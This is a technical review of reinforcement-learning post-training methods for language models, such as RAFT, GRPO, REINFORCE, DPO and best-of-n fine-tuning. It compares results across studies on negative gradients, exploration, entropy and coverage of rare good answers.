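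RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 rounds, then slowed sharply, and GRPO overtook it. This change isn't visible in the final scores, and an experimenter who stopped after 100 rounds would have concluded that negative gradients slow learning. RAFT++'s entropy fell much faster than GRPO's on both models, and its progress slowed once the entropy had settled at a low level. Xiong and colleagues infer that a low-entropy policy produces too few new lines of reasoning to keep improving.

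### Prompts with only wrong answers

REINFORCE used both right and wrong answers, yet it scored below RAFT++ on both models. In this experiment it gave each correct answer a weight of +1 and each wrong one −1, with no baseline. Xiong and colleagues suspected that prompts on which all four answers were wrong lowered its scores. Such prompts are common. For example, a model that solves a problem 20% of the time gets all four answers wrong 41% of the time.

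They tested this on Llama by removing different groups of answers from REINFORCE's training data:

- Dropping the prompts with only wrong answers raised the training reward substantially, by more than any other single change.
- Dropping the prompts with only correct answers did little.
- Dropping both kinds gave slightly better reward and steadier entropy.
- Dividing by the standard deviation as well, as GRPO does, added almost nothing.

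"A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning" concludes that GRPO's edge over REINFORCE comes mostly from ignoring prompts with only wrong answers, which GRPO does because their advantages are all zero. REINFORCE without prompts whose answers were all wrong or all correct scored 56.4% on Qwen and 28.5% on Llama, level with GRPO.

Subtracting each prompt's average score also sets every weight to zero when all the answers are wrong, since −1 minus −1 is 0. But in one of their runs, that change alone did not improve the reward, and it increased the KL divergence. Ignoring these prompts therefore can't be the whole reason for GRPO's advantage. The ablation used one model and measured reward on the training problems, so it is better evidence that these prompts can do harm than that they account for the whole gap.

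Xiong and colleagues suggest that a wrong final answer is too coarse a label. A solution may contain nine sound steps and one mistake, yet the update lowers the probability of all ten. Suppose four answers open with the same sensible step. If two are right and two are wrong, the updates to that step cancel. If all four are wrong, REINFORCE lowers the step's probability four times, with nothing to offset this. GRPO's weights sum to zero within each group, so the updates to a shared step roughly cancel, apart from differences in answer length. The objection therefore applies most strongly to raw penalties, although even GRPO will penalize a good step that happens to appear more often in the wrong answers.

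### Removing one part at a time

Removing negatives hurt performance far more in an experiment on judging code. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to pick the only correct program from two to five candidates without running them. They started from versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters that had already learned to write long reasoning. Every method made the same number of updates.

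The full method was GRPO. RAFT removed the negatives but drew new samples after every update. DPO kept the negatives but trained on a fixed dataset. SFT on the correct answers from that dataset removed both negatives and fresh samples. A fourth run kept GRPO but used ordinary instruction-tuned models, which write short explanations. The scores are averages over four test sets, where random guessing would score 32.1%.

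| Training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GRPO | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| No negatives (RAFT) | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% |
| No fresh samples (DPO) | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% |
| Neither (SFT) | 18.7% | 39.9% | 58.6% |
| No long reasoning | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% |

Removing negatives lowered performance by 12.1, 12.3 and 13.3 points as the models got larger, an average of about 12.6. The drop from training on a fixed dataset shrank from 23.3 points to 9.2 and then 6.7, while the drop from removing long reasoning grew from 9.0 to 26.3.

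Removing negatives and fresh samples together lowered scores by 25.7, 25.2 and 21.9 points. For the two larger models, this is slightly more than the sum of the drops from removing each separately (21.5 and 20.0), which suggests that each partly compensates for the loss of the other. The 1.5B model doesn't follow this pattern, but DPO alone had already lowered its score below random guessing.

Many of the errors were failures to give a verdict at all, which the scoring counted as wrong. At 1.5B, only 43% of DPO's answers and 73% of RAFT's ended in a readable choice, compared with 99% of GRPO's. Dividing each score by the share of readable answers gives the accuracy among those answers:

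| Training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GRPO | 44.7% | 69.8% | 83.9% |
| No negatives (RAFT) | 44.0% | 62.2% | 69.2% |
| No fresh samples (DPO) | 48.8% | 59.3% | 74.3% |

On this measure, removing negatives lowers the score by less than 1 point at 1.5B, 7.6 at 7B and 14.7 at 14B. Training on a fixed dataset lowers it by about 10 points at both larger sizes and not at all at the smallest. These figures may overstate the performance of methods whose models failed to finish on the hardest problems. Still, they suggest that the smallest model mainly learned from negatives to finish its answers, while the largest learned to judge code. GRPO also subtracted a point for unreadable answers, a penalty RAFT could not use.

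The details of RAFT mattered as much as the lack of negative examples. At 14B, training on every correct answer gave 51.2%, while keeping at most five per prompt gave 67.2%. Without the cap, easy prompts supplied most of the data and the model overfitted to them. The cap added 16 points, more than the 13.3 points by which capped RAFT trailed GRPO. RAFT++, which adds importance ratios and clipping, scored 60.4%, so these additions did not close the gap here, though they nearly did in mathematics. Even with the cap, RAFT weighted prompts differently from GRPO, had no KL penalty, and used twice the learning rate.

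The size of the gap also varied with the base model and the test. On Olmo 3 7B, which is from a different model family, RAFT scored 70.7% and GRPO 76.1%, a gap of 5.4 points instead of 12.3. Venkatkrishna and colleagues used the Qwen models to choose among 16 programs for each of 1,055 new coding problems. At the three model sizes, RAFT's choices were correct 18.3%, 22.0% and 23.3% of the time, and GRPO's were correct 19.9%, 22.8% and 24.8% of the time. There was little room for a large gap, because choosing at random scored 15.6% and always choosing a correct program when there was one would have scored only 26.2%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

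### Collapse in small models

In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) call negative feedback indispensable. They trained three small instruction-tuned models on 1,800 grade-school mathematics problems, using LoRA adapters and eight answers per problem. In one run they set GRPO's negative advantages to zero, and in another they used RAFT, training on the highest-scored answer to each problem. The table gives average accuracy on five English-language mathematics benchmarks.

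| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.8% | 32.8% | 17.2% |
| GRPO | 25.6% | 37.3% | 20.1% |
| GRPO, positive advantages only | 17.0% | 35.7% | 19.8% |
| RAFT | 8.7% | 36.0% | 19.0% |
| REINFORCE on raw scores | 22.6% | 30.9% | 19.0% |

The Llama starting score is the mean of the five benchmark results; the paper prints 13.4%, which doesn't match them.

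The 0.5B model collapsed within 20 steps under both RAFT and positive-only GRPO, and its answers shrank to almost nothing. The losses were small on the larger models. On the 1.5B model, RAFT recovered 71% of GRPO's gain, but that figure depends heavily on AMC23, a contest benchmark where RAFT happened to beat GRPO by 5 points. Scores on AMC23 move in steps of 2.5 points. Without it, RAFT recovered 42% of the gain. Neither percentage is reliable, because the total gain was only about 5 points and each method was run once.

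The reward may also explain the collapse. An answer earned 1 point for being correct and 0.1 for following the required format. When all eight answers to a problem were wrong, RAFT could still select one for its format alone and train on it at full weight. Positive-only GRPO had the same problem, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. If all eight answers were wrong and only one followed the format, its advantage would be +2.65, the same as for a lone correct answer when all eight earned equal format points. A weak model could therefore learn that a short, well-formatted guess is as good as a solution.

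REINFORCE on raw scores also had no negative gradient, since no score was below zero, but it gave format alone only a tenth of the weight of correctness. It improved the 0.5B model by 2.8 points, so a lack of negative gradients isn't enough to cause the collapse. The same method made the 1.5B model worse, so the reward can't explain all the results either. REINFORCE's KL penalty, which RAFT lacked, may also have helped protect the 0.5B model.

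Negative gradients seem to have made training more robust to a flawed reward and a high learning rate. Carrino and colleagues didn't test RAFT with a correctness filter, though most developers would use one.

### Training on only right or only wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues split the policy gradient into two parts and trained a separate model with each, so that one learned only from correct answers and the other only from wrong ones. They sampled eight answers to each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH benchmark and compared both models with PPO and GRPO.

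They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k shows how many problems a model can solve at all. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves every problem 30% of the time before training, and after training it solves half of them 70% of the time and the rest never. Its pass@1 rises from 30% to 35%, but its pass@16 falls from 99.7% to 50%.

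On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on correct answers raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k below the base model's for k above 8. Training on wrong answers alone gave a higher pass@k than the base model at almost every k up to 256, and a pass@1 close to that of PPO and GRPO.

The results were clearer on Qwen3-4B, which Zhu and colleagues ran with its long-reasoning mode switched off. Penalizing wrong answers gave a pass@1 of 94.0% on MATH and GRPO gave 93.9%, both close to the 94.5% that the untrained model scores with that mode switched on. Rewarding correct answers brought no improvement. Penalizing the model's short wrong answers was enough to bring out its existing ability to reason at length, while rewarding its short correct ones reinforced its habit of answering briefly.

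Positive-only and negative-only training have the same expected gradient, so the differences between them must come from noise, large steps and repeated use of each batch. On problems that the model always solves, positive-only training can still drift toward a few solutions, while negative-only training makes no update. Entropy did fall quickly under positive-only training and stayed close to the base model's under negative-only training, with PPO and GRPO in between.

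*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on three models and got a less favorable result for wrong answers. For comparison, it used DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that trains on both correct and wrong answers.

| Starting model | Only correct answers | Only wrong answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | improved | improved | improved most |
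| Qwen3-8B-Base | guessed answers without reasoning | no steady progress, garbled text | improved |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | got worse | got worse | improved |

Only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already seen a lot of mathematical reasoning, improved when trained on wrong answers alone. This matches the prediction from the toy example that pushing a model away from an error helps when its other options are good. Under the same training, Qwen3-8B-Base kept moving probability away from its likely tokens until it produced nonsense. With positive-only training, it failed in a way similar to the models Carrino and colleagues trained without negatives, which also stated answers with no reasoning on a number puzzle.

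Stale samples may have made the problem worse. Tang and colleagues collected answers to 512 prompts at a time and updated the model on 32 at a time, so the later updates penalized answers from an older version of the model. Their batches were 16 times the size of their updates, compared with four times for Zhu and colleagues.

Both studies found that giving wrong answers extra weight helps when training also includes correct ones. Tang and colleagues got their best validation result on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by weighting correct answers half as heavily as wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues' weighted method beat DAPO by about 1 point on each of Tang and colleagues' three models. But the extra weight also widened the gap between the probabilities computed by the software that generates answers and those computed by the software that trains the model, which can destabilize a run.

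### Exploration or information about errors

Negative gradients could help in two ways. They may preserve exploration by keeping the policy spread out enough to find solutions it doesn't yet favor, or they may carry information about which mistakes the model should stop making. If exploration is the whole benefit, any other way of keeping entropy up should work just as well. If the information matters, the choice of which answers to penalize should affect the results.

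Xiong and colleagues came closest to a direct test of exploration. They still trained RAFT++ only on correct answers, but raised its upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, a change known as "clip higher". The ordinary limit restricts only less likely tokens: a token with probability 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, while a token with probability 0.9 never can, because 0.9 × 1.2 is more than 1. Raising the limit therefore lets unusual steps in correct answers gain more probability. On Llama, this steadied the entropy and gave a higher reward late in training. Part of RAFT++'s plateau therefore came from a loss of exploration that developers can prevent without training on wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues reported only training reward for this test, so it is unknown how much of the remaining gap to GRPO the change closes on new problems.

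Tang and colleagues found further evidence by changing the weights of individual tokens. Their results match the toy example. Extra weight on unlikely tokens in correct answers raised entropy, and so did extra weight on likely tokens in wrong answers. The opposite choices lowered it. They then built a method that emphasizes both of the entropy-raising groups early in training, and tested each on Qwen3-8B-Base:

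| Tokens with extra weight | Average on three mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| Unlikely tokens in correct answers | 50.8% |
| Likely tokens in wrong answers | 50.8% |
| Both | 53.2% |

Encouraging exploration through correct answers helped exactly as much as encouraging it through wrong ones. However, all four runs kept the ordinary negative gradient, so they show that more exploration helps but not whether it can replace that gradient.

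Other results are hard to explain by exploration alone. Zhu and colleagues raised pass@1 by training only on wrong answers. Keeping a model's answers varied does not make them more accurate, so the gain had to come from which answers the training penalized. Prompts with only wrong answers supply plenty of negative gradient, but they lowered the reward on Llama, which also suggests that the choice of penalized answers matters.

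The code-judging experiment adds a case where exploration should matter little. The model chose among at most five programs and GRPO drew 16 answers per prompt, so even random guessing would include the right choice at least 97% of the time. RAFT should rarely have lacked correct answers to learn from, yet at 14B it ended 13 points behind GRPO. However, the choice is only the last step of a long chain of reasoning, and RAFT may have lost variety in that reasoning. Its training reward stalled and even declined in the larger models.

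Both mechanisms therefore seem to contribute, in proportions that depend on the model and the task. A clearer test, which none of these five studies ran, would add an entropy bonus to RAFT++ and tune it so that entropy matched GRPO's throughout training, with the same prompt weights in both runs. Any remaining gap would be hard to attribute to lost exploration.

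## Good answers that the model rarely samples

Keeping entropy high makes a model's answers more varied, but the best answer can still be so unlikely that the model never samples it. Every method in this comparison learns from answers that some model has produced, so they all depend on coverage, the probability that the reference model already gives to high-reward answers.

### The number of samples needed

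If a good answer has probability p, then n samples all miss it with probability (1−p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once:

$$n = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Probability of the answer | Samples for a 95% chance | Chance that 16 samples include it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 299 | 15% |
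| 0.001 | 2,995 | 1.6% |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | 0.0016% |

To measure coverage over many prompts, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, average the expected number of draws:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(Y^*_x \mid x)}\right],$$

where Y*_x is the set of best answers to prompt x. A small C means good coverage. The hardest prompts dominate the average. If the best answer has probability 0.5 on nine prompts and 0.001 on a tenth, its average probability is 0.45, but C is 102. Best-of-n misses the best answer at most a fraction C/n of the time, so an error rate of ε takes about C/ε samples per prompt.

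*The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-n and later training to succeed, but coverage is hard to measure. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) notes that base models often catch up with their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts, but also that large sampling budgets can produce correct answers by accident. For example, if the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 95% chance of hitting it within 2,995 attempts, which is no evidence that the model can produce a sound solution.

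### Why selection stalls and small steps can succeed

Because best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, one round of RFT barely helps with a one-in-a-million answer.

Repeated rounds can still reach a rarely sampled good answer if partly right answers score higher than wrong ones. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the model gets each one right independently with probability 1/4, and the reward counts the correct steps. The model then gets all ten right about once in a million samples. Each round picks the best of 16 answers per prompt and trains a student on them. Suppose also that the student exactly matches the winners' average accuracy per step and treats the steps as independent.

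| Rounds | Correct steps, on average | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 7.8 | 7.9% |
| 3 | 9.7 | 76% |

The first round almost never produces a complete solution, but it makes every step more reliable, so the next round starts from better answers. Three rounds use 48 samples per prompt in total. Drawing all 48 in one round raises the chance of a complete solution to only 0.4%.

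If the reward is 1 for a complete solution and 0 otherwise, expert iteration has almost nothing to train on, because 48 samples from the original model include a complete solution for about one prompt in 22,000.

Policy gradients face the same problem. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) analyzed a simplified language model with fixed features. On prompts that the base model answers correctly with probability α, the number of scored answers needed grows roughly as 1/α. On prompts where the base model does little better than guessing, rewarding only the final answer can require a number of scored answers exponential in the answer's length. Checking the answer after every token reduces the worst case to roughly the length times the number of options per token. For a ten-token answer with four options per token, the worst case falls from about a million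 (4¹⁰) to about 40.

Experiments with language models show the same dependence. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B-Base stalled near 10% exact matches under a sparse reward. A version that had first learned the correct derivation through SFT quickly reached about 85%. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compared GRPO runs on problems of different difficulty. Training on problems that the model occasionally solved gave the best average score in all three model settings, though it beat training on the full set by less than a point. Training on only hard problems lowered average scores by 1.1 to 11.2 points. GRPO's large gain on hard problems in Chaudhry's study fits this pattern, since the base model already solved 29% of them.

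### When reward rises and coverage falls

Even a reward that rises along the way can lead a policy gradient away from the best answer. Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability 1/6, a decent answer has reward 0.9 and probability 1/2, and the remaining 1/3 of the probability is spread over many answers with reward 0. The average reward J is about 0.62.

If each answer has its own logit, an exact REINFORCE step changes that logit in proportion to π(r − J), which is 0.064 for the best answer and 0.142 for the decent one. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the best answer is less likely than before, even though the average reward has gone up. Exact best-of-4 distillation would raise the best answer's probability from 17% to 52%, because it uses only the ranking, not how close the top two scores are.

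Huang, Jiang and colleagues call this effect coverage collapse and prove that it can be severe. They construct a one-prompt problem with C no greater than 6 on which REINFORCE drives the best answer's probability almost to zero before it recovers. The number of steps needed to get within ε of the maximum reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε. Neither exact gradients nor a KL penalty toward the base model prevents the collapse. The proof concerns a worst case, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real training.

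One remedy is to periodically reset the reference model for the KL penalty to the latest policy. Between two resets, the exact solution multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. This can never make the highest-reward answer less likely. A strong penalty keeps each stage easy to optimize, and repeated resets let the policy move far from the base model.

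### Reward peaks in likely and unlikely places

Tajwar and colleagues built a series of tasks to test when fresh samples and negative gradients matter. The methods they compared performed about equally well when the reward peaked where the reference model already put most of its probability, but differed in performance when the peak lay elsewhere.

The simplest task is a bandit problem, in which the model makes one choice and receives one reward. An answer consists of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and its reward is the average of its tokens' rewards. The reference policy favors tokens numbered around 15. One reward function peaks at token 20 and the other at token 70. Under the paper's definitions, token 70 is about an eighth as likely as token 20, so an answer of ten token 70s is about a billion times less likely than one of ten token 20s. But partly good answers still receive partial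 reward, as in the ten-step example.

Three further tasks train language models with rewards based on answer length:

| Task | Ideal length | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Mode Length | 203, the dataset's average | typical lengths |
| Min Length | 0 | typical lengths |
| Skew Length | 0 | 95% of answers cut short at random, 5% left as the SFT model wrote them |

The true reward is known exactly in these tasks, but the policy-gradient runs optimized a reward model trained on the preference pairs. Skew Length is harder because its preference pairs also differ from the reference model's own answers.

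Tajwar and colleagues also used two realistic datasets. On AlpacaFarm, they trained Pythia 1.4B on pairs of its own answers. On UltraFeedback, they trained Mistral 7B on answers from several models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A gold reward model scored the results in both cases.

### Fresh, stale and reused samples

To test staleness, Tajwar and colleagues kept each update at 64 answers and varied how many answers the model generated in each round of sampling. With 256 answers per round, for example, the last of four updates used answers from a model three updates old. Each answer was used only once, so reuse could not affect the result.

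Fresher samples made PPO learn faster on Min Length, and the gap between fresh and stale samples was larger on Skew Length. Freshness hardly mattered on Mode Length. REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression (RWR) showed similar patterns, apart from some unstable runs, and fresher samples also helped both methods on AlpacaFarm. RWR trains on every sampled answer with a weight of exp(r/β), so it is a graded form of RFT with no negative gradient. Repeated best-of-n training on the bandit problem also learned faster with fresh samples for both reward functions, but stale samples did much less harm when the peak was at token 20.

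On Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch of samples as with one. Best-of-n training did better with two passes than with one, but too many passes hurt it. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's clipping, which best-of-n training lacks. Without clipping, extra passes keep pulling the model back toward the older policy that generated the answers.

In expert iteration, the best number of training passes over the samples depends on how much compute sampling takes. A second pass can help the model learn more from samples that take a lot of compute to generate, but a tenth may stop it from exploring.

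### Negative gradients on fixed data

Tajwar and colleagues tested the effect of negative gradients separately by comparing methods that all trained on fixed data. SFT on the preferred answers matched DPO on Mode Length but did much worse on Min Length and Skew Length. DPO also raised the gold reward more than SFT did on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback.

Tajwar and colleagues tested this more directly in the bandit problem by adding a term that lowered the probability of the losing answers. This made best-of-n training much better for both reward functions, and nearly as good as IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between preferred and rejected answers. Because the added term could decrease without limit, they applied it only to answers whose probability was still above a threshold. In a simpler version with one-token answers, plain best-of-n training beat IPO when the reward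 peaked among answers the model was already likely to give.

The probability taken from rejected answers doesn't always go to preferred ones. On AlpacaFarm, DPO lowered the probability of both, so other answers must have gained. On UltraFeedback, it raised the probability of preferred answers and lowered that of rejected ones. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that the larger model and the greater differences between paired answers made this possible. SFT on the preferred answers raised the probability of both kinds on both datasets.

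Fresh samples and negative gradients worked best together. The table gives final results, with the reported spread after each ±. Higher is better in the bandit problem, and shorter is better in the other two tasks.

| Method | Fresh samples | Negative gradient | Bandit, peak at token 70 | Min Length | Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or IPO, fixed data | no | yes | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 11.8 ± 14.0 |
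| RWR | yes | no | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 65.5 ± 36.7 | 15.8 ± 9.3 |
| PPO | yes | yes | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 20.5 ± 25.4 | 15.8 ± 11.1 |
| DPO or IPO, fresh samples | yes | yes | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The comparison between RWR and PPO comes closest to isolating the effect of the negative gradient. In the bandit problem, RWR recovered about 95% of PPO's gain over the starting policy, whose reward works out to about 0.04, even though the best answers were extremely rare. On Min Length, PPO's answers were much shorter on average, but the spreads are too wide to rank the two methods with confidence. On Skew Length, the two tied.

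DPO with fresh samples did better than PPO on both length tasks. It took 0.4 hours on each, while PPO took 4.8 and 7.3 hours. PPO's results therefore understate what a method with fresh samples and negative gradients can do on these tasks.

### Mode-seeking and mode-covering objectives

Tajwar and colleagues explain these results with the two directions of KL divergence. SFT on good answers minimizes the forward KL, which raises the probability of all the answers that are likely under the target. This is called mode-covering, where a mode is a peak in a probability distribution. KL-penalized reinforcement learning minimizes the backward KL, which is mode-seeking because it tends to concentrate probability on good answers to which the student already gives high probability.

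For a model with a separate logit for each answer, let p be an answer's current probability, q its target and η the learning rate. One gradient step changes log p by

$$\text{forward: } \eta\,(q-p) + \text{constant}, \qquad \text{backward: } \eta\, p\left[\log\frac{q}{p} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\right] + \text{constant}.$$

The constants keep the probabilities summing to one. The table shows a single step at η = 1 for a model with two good answers and one bad one.

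| Answer | Current | Target | After forward step | After backward step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, A | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.246 | 0.186 |
| Good, B | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.053 | 0.030 |
| Bad | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.700 | 0.784 |

A starts out 5 times as likely as B. The forward step reduces that ratio to 4.6, while the backward step increases it to 6.3. With enough training, both objectives would reach the target in this example. Tajwar and colleagues argue that real runs usually stop before that point, and that committing to one good answer can improve results sooner than raising the probability of every good answer.

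This account is incomplete for rare answers. In the example, the forward step gives the good answers more total probability, because the backward update is multiplied by p, which makes it small for rare answers. Tajwar and colleagues prove that the backward KL separates two equally likely answers with different targets more sharply than the forward KL does, but their proof requires the answers' current probability to exceed a value between the two targets. The result therefore describes how a model chooses among answers it already produces fairly often and doesn't explain how it finds a rare one.

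The table also gives the forward step an advantage that it may not have with real data. B's assumed share of the training answers is 45%, but its share of the reference model's samples is only 2%. Best-of-n selection would need an n of at least 23 to raise B's share from 2% to 45%.

Negative gradients on fixed data can be mode-seeking too. Tajwar and colleagues show that when training lowers the probability of a bad answer, the freed probability goes disproportionately to answers that are already likely, as in the earlier toy model.

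They also state a lemma that weighted likelihood training on fresh samples is mode-seeking, even without negative weights. The proof assumes that both this kind of training and reinforcement learning optimize the KL-penalized reward objective. This is a simplification, because methods such as RAFT and RWR don't necessarily optimize the same penalty. But the first-step result for filtered fine-tuning supports the main point, since training on fresh correct answers follows the reward gradient on average.

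Whether a method is mode-covering or mode-seeking depends on more than whether it is RFT or reinforcement learning. One-round RFT imitates a fixed target and is mode-covering. Expert iteration becomes more like a policy gradient as its rounds get shorter, but several passes over each batch make it more like imitation again.

Results on shortening formal proofs fit this distinction. In *ProofOptimizer* (2025), expert iteration did better when the shortest of 32 attempts counted, and reinforcement learning did better with a single attempt. During GRPO training, single-attempt results approached the initial best-of-32 results, while best-of-32 results improved only slightly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts an extreme version of this effect, in which a weak KL penalty pushes a model toward a few reliably correct answers if it cannot represent the ideal distribution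 over correct answers.

### Self-improvement as sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, calculated how many samples SFT on best-of-n answers needs and compared this with a reinforcement-learning method. They studied a model that improves without outside feedback by using its own log-probability as the reward:

$$r_{\mathrm{self}}(x,y) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x).$$

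Sharpening moves probability toward the answers that the model itself scores highest. When the score is an answer's probability under the model, the target is the most likely complete answer, which picking the most likely token at each step may miss. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. If A leads to two equally likely endings and B to only one, the most likely complete answer starts with B and has probability 0.4. Token-by-token selection instead starts with A and ends at an answer with probability 0.3.

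Their theory asks for a student that gives the likeliest answer a probability of at least 1−δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. C is the coverage coefficient defined earlier, with the model's likeliest answer as the best one. Leaving out constants and the allowance for an unlucky training set, SFT on best-of-n answers needs

$$\text{prompts} \approx \frac{\log|\Pi|}{\delta\,\varepsilon}, \qquad n \approx \frac{C\,\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{total samples} \approx \frac{C\,\log|\Pi|\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2},$$

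where |Π| is the number of models that training could choose from. Doubling C doubles the samples needed per prompt. Halving ε doubles both the number of prompts and the samples per prompt, so it quadruples the total. The result assumes that the student can represent the best-of-n policy exactly.

Huang, Block and colleagues also prove a lower bound: in the worst case, any method that only draws answers and reads their probabilities needs about C log|Π|/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. SFT on best-of-n answers is therefore close to optimal when δ is fixed. Choosing n separately for each prompt can reduce the dependence on accuracy from 1/ε² to 1/ε, but the lower bound doesn't apply to that setting.

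The reinforcement-learning version fits a DPO-like loss to pairs of answers from the reference model. Its bound is

$$\text{total samples} \approx \frac{C_{\mathrm{conc}}}{\gamma^2\,\delta^2\,\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. It draws only two answers per prompt, but needs many more prompts. C_conc is at least as large as C because it concerns coverage for every policy that training might consider, and not just for the best answer. The likeliest answer must also be at least 1+γ times as likely as any other.

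The margin in reward between the top two answers matters because reinforcement learning maximizes average reward. If the margin is tiny, a policy that favors the second-best answer loses very little reward, so training must be extremely precise to tell the two apart. Best-of-n picks the better answer whenever both are in the sample, however small the margin.

Reinforcement learning has an advantage over RFT when it explores deliberately, but these bounds show none when both use samples from the reference model. Huang, Block and colleagues analyzed XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to a DPO-like loss and draws new answers as it learns. Its bound replaces coverage with a measure of how hard the set of possible models is to explore. In a simplified model with d fixed features, the number of samples XPO needs grows only polynomially with d, whereas SFT on best-of-n answers can need exponentially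 many.

Exploration helps in that model because trying one answer gives the learner information about the rewards of untried answers. If the rewards were unrelated, the learner would still have to find the best answer by chance. The theorem also requires a margin and limits on the log-probabilities, and it covers only the number of samples needed, not whether the computation is practical.

In their training experiments, Huang, Block and colleagues tested only the SFT version. They drew 50 answers per prompt and trained on the one to which the original model assigned the highest probability. At the best checkpoint of each run, Phi-3.5-Mini's relative gain in accuracy over greedy decoding from the original model was 19% on MATH, 12% on a set of logic questions and 2% on GSM8K. The experiments confirm that SFT can train a model to retain some of the gain from best-of-n selection, but they don't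 test the predicted advantage of exploration. That advantage doesn't necessarily extend to standard PPO and GRPO, which have no exploration bonus like XPO's.

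## Which causes the comparison isolates

Comparing RFT with full reinforcement learning cannot test the assumptions behind three conclusions that the results so far suggest: most of the gain does not require policy gradients, negative gradients supply the rest, and there is a gain at all because judging an answer is easier than writing one. Evidence for each assumption has to come from other experiments.

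### Whether policy gradients are unnecessary

The argument has three premises:

- RFT lacks the policy gradient that full reinforcement learning uses.
- RFT recovers most of the gain.
- A part contributes little if removing it costs little.

If RFT recovers most of the gain without a policy gradient, then a developer in that setting didn't need one for most of the gain. The stronger claim, that a policy gradient contributes little when it is present, also assumes that a part is unimportant whenever removing it loses little of the gain. That assumption is false when another part can do the same job.

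In this invented example, a model scores 40 before training, and the table gives its score after training with each combination of two parts.

| | No negative gradient | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Old samples | 40 | 60 |
| Fresh samples | 60 | 60 |

Suppose either of two parts is enough for a method's full 20-point gain. Removing one part doesn't lower the score, but removing both loses all 20 points. Two researchers who each removed a different part would both conclude that their part was useless. If the model instead needs both parts to rise from 40 to 60, removing either one loses 20 points, and adding the two losses would seem to account for 40 points of a 20-point gain.

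The interaction between the parts shows which case applies. If f₁₁ is the score with both parts, f₁₀ and f₀₁ the scores with one, and f₀₀ the score with neither, the interaction is

$$I = f_{11} - f_{10} - f_{01} + f_{00}.$$

The interaction is −20 in the table, +20 in the opposite case, and 0 when the two contributions add together. Calculating it takes all four scores, and a comparison of RFT with PPO supplies only two. The code-judging experiment by Venkatkrishna and colleagues had all four. The interaction there was −3.6 points for the 7B model and −2.0 for the 14B model, so the two parts overlapped slightly.

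In simple problems, fresh samples and negative gradients can fully replace each other. In the two-lever example, repeatedly drawing new samples would eventually eliminate pulls of the worse lever. A penalty on each failed pull equal to the reward for a success would do the same, because the worse lever's successes and failures would then cancel out.

RFT can also be a policy-gradient method. With a right-or-wrong score and fresh samples, training on all the correct answers is REINFORCE without a baseline. RAFT is close to this, and it recovered 84% to 88% of GRPO's gain in the mathematics experiment by Xiong and colleagues. That result suggests that a developer can do without a baseline and negative weights, but hardly that policy gradients are unnecessary.

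One-round RFT is the best test of the conclusion because it drops the policy gradient, but it also provides the weakest evidence for it. It recovered little of the gain in AlpacaFarm with human judges and none on Chaudhry's curated prompts with greedy decoding. ReST beat PPO after a single round of sampling, but that PPO run had barely improved on its starting model.

### Gains that need no judge

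Even a high share may consist partly of improvements that any training on a model's own answers would bring. Researchers can measure these improvements by adding an arm that trains on unselected answers. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, sampled one answer to each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and ran SFT on the rest without checking whether the programs worked. All six models improved on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, by 2.1 to 12.9 points. The largest gain took Qwen3-30B-Instruct from 42.4% to 55.3%.

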